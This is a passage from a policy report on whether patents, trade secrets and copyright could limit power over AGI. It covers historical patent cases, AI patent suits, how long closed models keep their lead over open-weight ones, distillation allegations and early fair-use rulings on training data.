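During the Second World War, the US government kept thousands of inventions secret, roughly the reverse of opening patents. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) studies more than 11,000 patent applications that the patent office placed under secrecy orders, many of them on radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the examination of the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad. The office lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war, but the government can still issue new ones.

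Gross compared these inventions with similar ones that had stayed open. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but other inventors built on the secret inventions less often and later, and companies were slower to bring them to market. Part of this difference could be because officials chose inventions with military uses, some of which may have had less value in peacetime.

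While a secrecy order lasted, the inventor had no patent to use against competitors, but competitors gained nothing because they did not know about the invention. Secrecy can therefore limit who has a technology more than a patent would.

### The aircraft patent pool

In 1906, the Wright brothers obtained a US patent on their method of keeping an aeroplane level by adjusting the wings. They sued a rival maker, Glenn Curtiss, and a federal appeals court upheld the patent in 1914. Curtiss also held patents that other makers needed. Anyone building a modern aeroplane in the United States therefore risked a patent claim from the Wright company, the Curtiss company or both.

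In 1917, the US government wanted large numbers of military aircraft, and Congress set aside $1 million to acquire the basic patents, by compulsion if necessary. A few months later, the manufacturers agreed to form a patent pool, in which owners let one another use their patents on fixed terms. Members of the new Manufacturers Aircraft Association paid $200 for each aeroplane they built. The company that owned the Wright patent received $135 of this and Curtiss's company received $40, until each had received $2 million. The remaining $25 funded the association.

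In the usual account, the pool ended a deadlock that had crippled the industry. American factories produced about 14,000 aircraft in 1918, compared with about 400 in 1916. But the army and navy were also ordering far more aircraft, and there is no similar industry without a pool for comparison. In *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up* (2015), Ron Katznelson and John Howells argue that the patents had not prevented anyone from building aeroplanes, and that the government used its position as almost the only customer to get them cheaply.

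Even if the sceptics are right about the deadlock, the pool ended the lawsuits and let new manufacturers in at a known price. The owners still received money, which may be why they accepted it. Congress's threat to take the patents probably also helped persuade them.

A pool can also suit its members better than the public. If every member can use the others' inventions, none gains much by inventing something first. The US Justice Department eventually brought an antitrust case against the aircraft pool on these grounds, and the pool closed in 1975. If five AI companies pooled their patents, they might stop suing one another but leave everyone else no better off, unless outsiders could join on the same terms.

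### Atomic energy

Congress abolished private patents in part of atomic energy because the technology was dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) or for using it in a weapon, and revoked any that already existed. If an invention also had peaceful uses, the owner could still enforce the patent against those uses. The owner of a pump patent, for example, could enforce it against a chemical factory but not against a plutonium plant.

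The Act promised just compensation to owners who lost their rights. Owners applied to the new Atomic Energy Commission, which took advice from a Patent Compensation Board. In setting the amount, the Commission had to consider how useful, new and important the invention was and whether federal money had paid for the research. Inventors who could no longer get a patent could apply for an award.

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome patented a way of slowing neutrons, which made nuclear reactions more likely and later helped American reactors produce plutonium. According to Simone Turchetti's *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (2006), the US government paid the inventors $300,000 in 1953, after years of negotiation.

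None of this opened the field to private companies. The same Act made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly every plant that could produce it. It also restricted information about weapons and the production of fissionable material, and disclosing that information in order to harm the United States could be punished by death. Companies therefore could not lawfully obtain the design or the plutonium for a bomb, even though they no longer risked infringing a patent on its design.

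To encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, Congress relaxed its ban on nuclear patents in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act allowed companies to own reactors under licence and limited the ban to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, which still cannot be patented. President Eisenhower had warned Congress that the few companies already working for the Atomic Energy Commission might use their head start to build a patent monopoly. The Act therefore allowed the Commission to require the owners of important patents filed during the next five years to license them.

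Congress wanted the government to control atomic energy, and private patents could have interfered. Abolishing them did not cause the government's monopoly, but the case shows that a single body can still control a technology that has no private patents. Foreign governments eventually broke the American monopoly on the bomb through their own research and, in the Soviet case, with the help of spies, and US patent law had little to do with it.

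A government that took over AGI could similarly ban patents on it, pay the developers, and keep the weights and data centres for itself. This would replace private monopoly with a more complete government monopoly.

### How far the comparison with AGI goes

In the chemical, Bell and court cases, the inventions had already been published, and the law only had to let people use them. Ostler has published few of its methods, so its competitors would learn nothing new if a court suspended its patents. Even the chemical firms, which could read the German patents, took years to learn what the patents left out.

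The Bell decree required Bell to supply American companies with technical information as well as licences. Foreign companies could use the patents free of charge but did not get the technical information, and Watzinger and colleagues found that the decree had a smaller effect on them. This suggests that an order to share methods might do more than an order to share patents. It would also be harder to enforce, since an engineer can comply and still leave out important details.

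Model weights are easier to put to use than a patent or a dye factory. Winthrop had Bayer's machines but could not run them without Bayer's supervisors. A competitor with a copy of Ostler's weights and suitable hardware could run the model without any of Ostler's engineers. The long delays in the chemical industry are a reasonable guide to how long a competitor would take to learn to train its own models, but not to how long it would take to start using a copied one. A competitor that depended on copied weights would fall behind again when Ostler trained a successor.

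When Bell's patents became free to use in 1956, small companies made good use of those on transistors and other electronics because they could build products and find customers without Bell's permission. The free patents were worth little to telephone makers because Bell controlled their customers. Companies that wanted to compete with Ostler would be in the telephone makers' position if they had to rent their computers from Ostler or its partners, even if they could use its methods freely.

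Most of these studies measured innovation, but the worry about AGI is the power of a leading company. A 20% increase in chemical patents or a 17% increase in citations doesn't show whether an industry's leading company became easier to resist. Bell kept its telecommunications monopoly for more than two decades after giving up its patents.

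## Patent filings, lawsuits and company surveys

A patent keeps rivals out only if its owner enforces it or rivals fear that the owner will. AI companies own many patents, but the large companies have mostly described theirs as protection against other companies' lawsuits.

### Patents as a deterrent

Microsoft had more US machine-learning patents from 2000 to 2015 than anyone else, but it also published source code and licensed some of its patents free of charge. This mix of patenting and sharing was typical of the companies that Calvin and Leung studied in 2020. Google, Amazon and Facebook had even called abstract software patents "a plague on computer-related industries" in a brief to the Supreme Court for the *Alice* case.

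The companies had commercial reasons to be open. Researchers wanted to publish their work, and Apple, whose secrecy had made it harder to recruit them, began to let them publish in 2017. Google gave away its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, hoping that people who built something with it would pay to run it on Google's computers.

Technology companies have also collected patents to deter lawsuits. Suppose a company sues a large rival for infringement. The rival searches its own thousands of patents for any that the company's products infringe, and sues back. Both then face heavy legal fees and the risk that a court will order them to stop selling a product, so neither wants to start. Suzanne Michel, a patent lawyer at Google, called this "mutually assured destruction" in 2013 and said that a company could not opt out of it. In 2011, during a wave of smartphone lawsuits, Google had paid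 $12 billion for the phone maker Motorola, and market analysts thought it mainly wanted the patents.

This kind of deterrence protects companies with many patents from one another, but not a new company, which has no patents to retaliate with and may have to buy a licence or drop a product. It also fails against patent trolls, which own patents but make nothing, so they have no products to sue over. A large portfolio is also expensive. At the fees Calvin and Leung list, a large company paid $12,600 to keep one US patent in force for its full term, or $126 million for ten thousand of them.

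A company that holds patents for defence could also later decide to use them against others. Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind said they did not hold patents to start fights. Facebook said only that its filings should not be read as a sign of its plans, and IBM said its patents reflected its commitment to research.

### Three scenarios from 2020

Calvin and Leung described three ways this could develop, which they meant as illustrations, not predictions. In one, the threat of countersuits deters companies from suing each other, and they keep publishing their research.

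In another scenario, one large company sues and the rest retaliate. Calvin and Leung suggested that IBM might sue first, because it had many AI patents and a struggling main business. Companies would then hide their research, partly because a published model could help prove that its developer had used a patented method. American universities might also be sued, since US law, unlike EU law, has no exemption for academic research.

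The remaining possibility was that developers would pool their patents. Members might set ethical conditions, such as refusing licences to makers of autonomous weapons.

So far, the large developers have been at peace with each other, as in the first scenario, but secretive, as in the second. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most expensive models.

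A simple explanation for this secrecy is that a company earning money from a model has more to lose by helping competitors than a company that publishes research to attract staff. Patent lawsuits probably did not cause it, because they have been rare. Even so, open weights with no restrictions on use were the second most common form of release in 2025, after paid access through an API.

### Who holds AI patents

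Patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010, according to Stanford HAI. China accounted for 74% of the 2024 total, the United States for 12% and Europe for 3%. The American share was 43% in 2015.

These totals depend heavily on what the researchers count as an AI patent. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from SCCEI, another Stanford research centre, reports 183,302 Chinese grants and 48,197 American grants in 2023. Stanford HAI's figures imply only about 121,000 worldwide that year. Both sources show China well ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

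China's patent lead gives Chinese companies little power to block foreign ones. A patent has force only in the country that granted it, and *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reports that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their applications abroad. A patent granted only in China cannot stop an American company from training a model in Texas, though it could make it harder to sell that model in China.

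Many of the Chinese patents may also be weak. Calvin and Leung noted that the Chinese government gave researchers financial incentives to file, regardless of the invention's value. Most Chinese technology patents were "utility models", which get a lighter examination and last only ten years. Owners let 37% of the stronger Chinese patents lapse early, compared with 15% of American ones. These figures date from 2018, so they may not describe recent AI patents well.

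Countries rank differently by patent citations. Stanford HAI found that American AI patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents, while Chinese patents received 30%. However, applicants everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country.

Even a perfect count of AI patents would not show how much they block. The three examples Stanford HAI gives cover a way of dividing computing resources among online services, a system for mapping natural hazards near infrastructure, and a headset display. None of them would prevent anyone from training a large language model.

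Counts by company have the same weakness. Calvin and Leung put Google's active patents at more than 50,000 across all its businesses. OpenAI started much later. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the IP law blog The IPKat, reported that OpenAI had spent two years applying for patents on the main uses of ChatGPT. It had asked for unusually fast decisions, and eleven of its patents and applications had appeared so far in 2024, according to Private Law Theory's *OpenAI's granted large language model (LLM) patents*. The IPKat found that these filings described the models' architecture and training only broadly, so competitors would not learn much from them.

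OpenAI's total of eleven and Google's 50,000 are not directly comparable, because Google's includes patents on products as varied as phones and drones, and patent offices publish applications only 18 months after filing. Still, Google's patents did not stop OpenAI from becoming a leading developer with hardly any of its own. In 2025, OpenAI released 19 notable models and Google released 12.

### OpenAI's promise

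OpenAI promised on 11 October 2024 to use its patents only in self-defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) reports that some attorneys took the pledge as a sign that the company expected lawsuits from competitors and patent trolls.

OpenAI's patent promise has large exceptions. As worded in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), it does not cover anyone who threatens or sues OpenAI, helps others do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". The patent law firm MBHB, in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), considers these exceptions so broad that the promise is worth less than it appears. For example, OpenAI could argue that a competitor harmed it by distilling its models. Crouch (2024), who writes about patent law, compares the promise to one Elon Musk made for Tesla in 2014 and suspects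 it may turn out to be mostly public relations.

It is also unclear whether a court would hold OpenAI to its pledge. *OpenAI’s patent pledge*, a journal article, says that a court first ruled on such a pledge in a British case between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, so there is little precedent. Law professor Shubha Ghosh, quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, points out that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

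### Patent lawsuits against developers

Several patent owners sued model developers in 2026. In the first of these cases, MITII, a California company, sued OpenAI in January over its video app Sora. One of the patents it relied on described sending a message with a cartoon character that would speak it aloud. PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI* records that the case lasted 119 days. The court found the patents ineligible because they claimed an abstract idea, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

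In April, the text-analytics company Semantic Engines sued Microsoft over its Copilot assistant. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Copilot Targeted in Inventor’s AI Search Patent Suit* (2026) says the three patents cover a way of searching many documents and date back to a February 2007 application. The company's founder had contacted Microsoft that year. If the patents run for 20 years from that application, they had less than a year left when Semantic Engines sued.

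The University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic in July over two neural-network patents on inventions by the university's professors. The foundation is a non-profit that licenses the university's inventions but is not part of the university, according to Brittain's corrected report for Reuters. It wants damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement. CNA's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* describes the case as probably the first patent suit against Anthropic. The court will first have to decide what the patents cover, which is likely to be slow, according to The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*.

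On 12 November, Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies sued Anthropic and OpenAI over five patents that two computer scientists had applied for in 2015 and 2016. Flinn claims the two companies built their businesses on abilities its patents cover, including reasoning, memory and programming, according to Antena 3's *Anthropic și OpenAI sunt date în judecată*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report. Weld's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* (2026) reports that the patents concern attention, the technique a language model uses to weigh how much the parts of a text matter to one another.

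None of these plaintiffs develops a leading model, and a developer's countersuit poses little threat to a foundation or patent-holding company that sells no AI. The foundation would gain nothing from taking Anthropic's Claude off the market and would presumably rather collect royalties. Royalties could still favour the largest developers, because a start-up would find it harder to pay them or fight the claim in court.

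Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 over trade secrets rather than patents or copyright, accusing it of recruiting xAI engineers to obtain secrets about the Grok chatbot. Konduparty (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case for good because xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged the engineers to bring confidential information or knowingly received it.

Developers rarely sue each other over patents, perhaps because the patents are too weak to be worth enforcing, or because they are strong enough that everybody is afraid to sue first. The public record would look much the same either way. It also leaves out small companies that dropped a product after a warning letter, and licences signed in private.

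AI patent lawsuits may become more common, because an owner can wait for most of a patent's life before suing. Ritti (2026), in *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*, notes that other inventors had cited the Tennessee patents widely but nobody had ever enforced them. Ritti thinks the case could lead other universities to re-examine their own patents. A developer that fell behind in AI might also sue over its patents, since it would have fewer sales to lose in a countersuit, or it might sell them to a patent troll.

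### What companies say protects their inventions

Lawsuits show only the patents that owners choose to enforce. Surveys ask companies directly how they keep competitors from copying them.

In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed managers of research laboratories in American manufacturing and received 1,478 replies (*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, 2000). The managers estimated the share of their recent innovations that each kind of protection had worked for. For new products, they put secrecy and lead time (being first to market) at just over 50% each. Patents ranked last among the main methods, behind good sales, service and manufacturing. For new production processes, which competitors rarely see, secrecy was clearly the most effective.

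A method of training an AI model is much more like a production process than a product. Customers see the model's answers, but not how the developer chose the training data or which settings it used.

Patents were much more useful in some industries than in others. Managers in drugs and medical equipment found them effective for more than half of their new products. Managers in computers found them effective for between 40% and 50%, but lead time mattered most in that industry.

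Companies kept applying for patents even though patents seemed to protect little. Besides preventing copying, the managers wanted to stop rivals from patenting related inventions, to have something to bargain with, and to avoid being sued. Makers of complex products such as semiconductors and telecommunications equipment were especially likely to use patents to force rivals to negotiate. AI systems also combine many separate inventions, so this finding fits the defensive strategy that Google later described.

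It also means the survey probably understated the value of patents. The managers took the question to be about profits from selling or licensing the patented invention itself, so a patent that deterred a lawsuit would have scored poorly. The survey also counted innovations without measuring what each was worth. A company might patent only a tenth of its inventions and still earn most of its profit from that tenth.

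Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, used later US Census Bureau survey data covering the whole economy from 2008 to 2015, with more than 40,000 businesses in each year's sample. Businesses rated various kinds of IP as very important, somewhat important or not important to them. Only 5% rated ordinary patents as very or somewhat important, and 14% rated trade secrets that way. Most businesses do no research, so the figures for individual industries are more useful.

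| Industry | Patents at least somewhat important | Trade secrets at least somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 53% | 63% |
| Information technology | 15% | 38% |
| Other manufacturing | 13% | 31% |
| Retail | 5% | 15% |
| All others | 2% | 9% |

Trade secrets came out ahead in every industry, and in information technology by more than two to one. But these percentages give a small software firm the same weight as a large one. Larger companies rated every kind of IP as more important than smaller ones did, and the 1.4% of businesses that obtained patents carried out 87% of all private research. AI developers with billions of dollars to spend may therefore care more about patents than the typical technology company.

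Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that companies that valued one kind of IP tended to value the others, which suggests that companies can't easily replace one kind with another. If so, a developer that lost its patents might not be able to make up for them with more secrecy. In information technology, however, fewer companies rely on patents than on secrecy. The Census Bureau did not ask about lead time, which had tied with secrecy for new products in 1994. A developer would keep its lead time even if a legislature abolished every IP right.

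## How long closed models keep their lead

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, while others, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, anyone with suitable hardware can have the same ability. The delay before this happens is roughly how long the closed developers, as a group, had that ability to themselves. In most measurements from 2026, the delay was three to seven months.

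### Two ways of measuring the delay

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better by this score. On average, that date was four months earlier.

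The result depends on what counts as "clearly better". Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations, a low threshold that favors open models. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average delay rose to six months.

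For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a likely range of about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, with a likely range of about 151 to 161. Kimi could therefore count as level with Gemini under the generous rule, but not under the strict one.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only computer hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It then matched each open model with an earlier closed model that had a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

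The testers also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. A model might also stall because it can't keep to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

Other measurements use different tests, so the figures below do not form a single trend. One comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, in which the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) compared models on a commercial index of difficult benchmarks. Two more come from the summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

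| Source | What it compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on a commercial index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2, short tasks | 4 months |
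| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A single benchmark can give a very different impression from a combined score. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's combined hacking score put the same model more than half a year behind.

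### Why the real lead may be longer

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions the developers had not seen. The public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and an open model may perform worse on those companies' machines than it should.

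Measuring from release dates can also understate the lead. *GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects newsletter article on Chinese developers, says that American companies tend to take months to release a finished model, and that Chinese companies use that time to improve their scores. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured delay is four months, but the company's staff had the model for seven months before it was matched. Interconnects thinks the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are very probably much stronger than anything Z.ai or Moonshot has in-house.

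A delay in months also doesn't measure how much better the leading model is. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the commercial index, it was 3.4 months behind the closed model with a comparable score, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its own index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. If progress speeds up, a constant four-month delay will mean a growing difference in ability.

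For many customers, however, the closed developers' lead is already worth little. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A business that needs software written or letters translated may prefer a model that is only as good as last winter's best but costs much less. Somebody who wanted to defeat a rival's cyber defences would care much more about having the best model, even for a few months.

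### Distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions focused on what Anthropic considers Claude's particular strengths, such as programming and using software tools.

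Anthropic also claimed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its questions to that model within 24 hours. If so, a competitor can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale, though training and testing the copy takes longer.

Other developers have made similar allegations. Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to the US Congress (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI traced the activity to more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI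 Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*).

The largest figure comes from Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is about nine times the total it had reported for the three companies in February. It now accused seven Chinese developers in total.

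Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Chinese government rejected the claims and promised countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real IP theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

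The numbers come from the companies making the accusations, and nobody has independently published server logs or training data that would confirm them. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it supports US restrictions on chip exports to China and used the February allegations to argue for them.

Even if every allegation is true, distillation may explain only part of the Chinese companies' progress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, because a few well-chosen answers can be useful. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of the Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers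 from an OpenAI model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train one of Alibaba's models.

Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also deserve credit. In an interview advertised in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, Grace Shao, who writes about Chinese AI, credits factors including talented staff, specialisation and cooperation on open-source work. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. Anthropic likewise says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

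Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a partial test of how much distillation matters. Early evidence suggested that they had reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If Chinese developers had relied heavily on Claude's answers, the models they trained afterwards should fall further behind. But in the autumn the technology publication The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model instead. If this unverified report is right, their later progress won't show how well they could do without distillation.

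OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun coordinating against unauthorised distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai. This could make copying harder for every smaller competitor, including American ones. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data for its own.

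### Employees who leave

Developers also lose knowledge when their engineers change jobs. A judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for lack of evidence that OpenAI had sought or knowingly received secrets.

The reason for the dismissal matters more than the result. Even if Ostler's engineers join a competitor whose next model improves sharply, Ostler still has to show what the competitor did. An engineer who remembers that a certain approach failed can save the new employer months of work without copying a file, and Ostler would struggle to prove it. A suit is easier to win when a departing employee downloaded documents and the new employer knew.

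Trade secret law can slow the spread of knowledge even when plaintiffs lose in court. A company that fears a lawsuit may tell new employees not to bring anything from their old employer, or keep them away from projects that resemble their old ones. These precautions rarely become public.

### Keeping the best models in-house

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company claimed it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely on sale (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). A week later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*).

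In later tests, AISI and its American counterpart found that K3 was far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But most customers don't buy a model for hacking. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that K3 "commoditizes frontier models". He thinks 98% of customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a difference of 1% or 2%.

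If customers won't pay for a small lead, a developer could try to profit from it in other ways. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) suggests that the leading companies could stop selling their strongest models and use them to build their own software businesses. Competitors could not distil a model they had no access to, and outsiders would be less likely to misuse it. But the developers could become conglomerates with a huge advantage over almost every other company.

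According to Big Technology, the temptation for a company to keep its best model to itself depends on the size of its lead. One or two companies far ahead would do best by selling their models at a high price. Several companies with equal models would earn little from selling them and would have to compete on the products they build with them. A company with a narrow lead, as Big Technology believes OpenAI and Anthropic have, might gain most by keeping its best model to itself and using it to make products that others can't yet match.

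A short lead would seriously weaken this plan. If an open-weight model caught up in four months, Ostler would have only that long to build products and win customers before other software companies had a similar tool. A rival developer could ruin the plan sooner by selling an equally capable model. Withholding would give Ostler much more power if its lead were long, because it could move into one industry after another before anyone caught up. Big Technology expects a company with a long lead to prefer selling access, but a company that wanted power more than revenue might still withhold its model.

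OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of withholding the best models. He said of OpenAI's technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". In August, he repeated his worry that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI could abandon his stated aim of sharing its technology under financial pressure or new leadership. At present, though, it also has a commercial reason to keep selling access to its best models, because withholding them would probably remove much of its income just as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

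Developers already delay releasing their models. American companies test theirs for months before release, and Semafor reported that the US government was asking for an extra month to check for security risks. Even Z.ai, which normally publishes its models' weights, at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3. Such delays may be sensible when a model could help criminals, but they also mean that for a while only the developer's own staff can use the model.

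If developers permanently withheld their best models, published measurements of their lead would become misleading, because Epoch AI can only score models that outsiders have tested. For example, if Ostler stopped releasing new models in 2027 but kept improving them in private, open-weight models would soon match its last release. The measured gap would then fall to zero even though the real gap was growing.

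### Law, secrecy and computing power

Open models lag behind closed ones for at least three possible reasons. Rivals may not know how the leaders built their models, they may lack the computing power and money to do the same, or the law may stop them. Comparing different groups of developers gives some idea of how much each reason matters.

American developers keep their methods secret from one another but can all afford large data centres. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. In April, Meta released one that scored 155. Secrecy gave none of these companies a long lead in released models, which suggests that it can't by itself stop a rival with enough resources from catching up. However, companies may hold models back until a competitor releases one, so one company may have been further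 ahead than these scores show.

Computing power doesn't explain everything either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi scored within two points of GPT-5, which had come out almost six months earlier. xAI probably used more than seven times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok scored lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok are speculative, but the differences are large enough to suggest that followers can reach an existing level of ability with much less computation than the company that reached it first. They may benefit from distillation, published research or knowing what is possible.

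Running a model also costs money. The hardware for the most capable version of Kimi K3 would cost several million dollars, so most people who downloaded its weights would have to rent machines. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) imagines four futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four. Even in the future where models are cheap and many companies can make them, customers depend on a few owners of hardware.

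Patents and copyright have no obvious effect on the delay. The developers' complaints about distillation mainly concern breaches of contract, and contracts did not prevent the campaigns Anthropic describes. Anthropic credits the later fall in distillation to technical safeguards. It also closed tens of thousands of accounts, which it could do without owning any IP.

Trade secret law is harder to separate from practical secrecy, because Ostler relies on both at once. An employee might leave the weights alone because of encryption, a good salary or fear of prosecution, and an outsider would see the same result in each case. Chinese developers differ from American ones in several ways, including their access to chips, their recruitment of staff and how easily an American court can reach them, so the measured delay doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

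If patents and copyright did not apply to AGI, developers could still keep the details of their models secret. Abolishing trade secret protection as well might let competitors catch up sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner.

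## Copyright lawsuits and licence deals over training data

Copyright gives an AI developer little power over its rivals, but it may give authors and publishers a claim over the developer's training data. If developers need permission for all of that data, copyright could hold back even the richest developers. It could also protect them from new competitors, which often can't afford to pay for permission. In the United States, the outcome depends mainly on how courts apply fair use.

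### Fair use and the first rulings on books

A judge deciding whether a copy is fair use weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The purpose and the market effect usually decide the case. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose, as when a critic quotes a novel to review it.

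Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models within two days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the company had built a digital library by buying printed books, scanning them and destroying the paper copies, and by downloading millions of books from pirate websites. Judge William Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use because Anthropic had paid for each copy and only changed its format. He held that training on books was also fair use, comparing it to the way people read books, remember their themes and style, and write something new.

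Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library differently and ordered a trial over it. The law firm Sher Tremonte explains in *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) that Anthropic kept the books even after deciding not to train on them, and that each one replaced a copy it could have bought. Alsup did not decide whether downloading a pirated book solely for training would be fair use.

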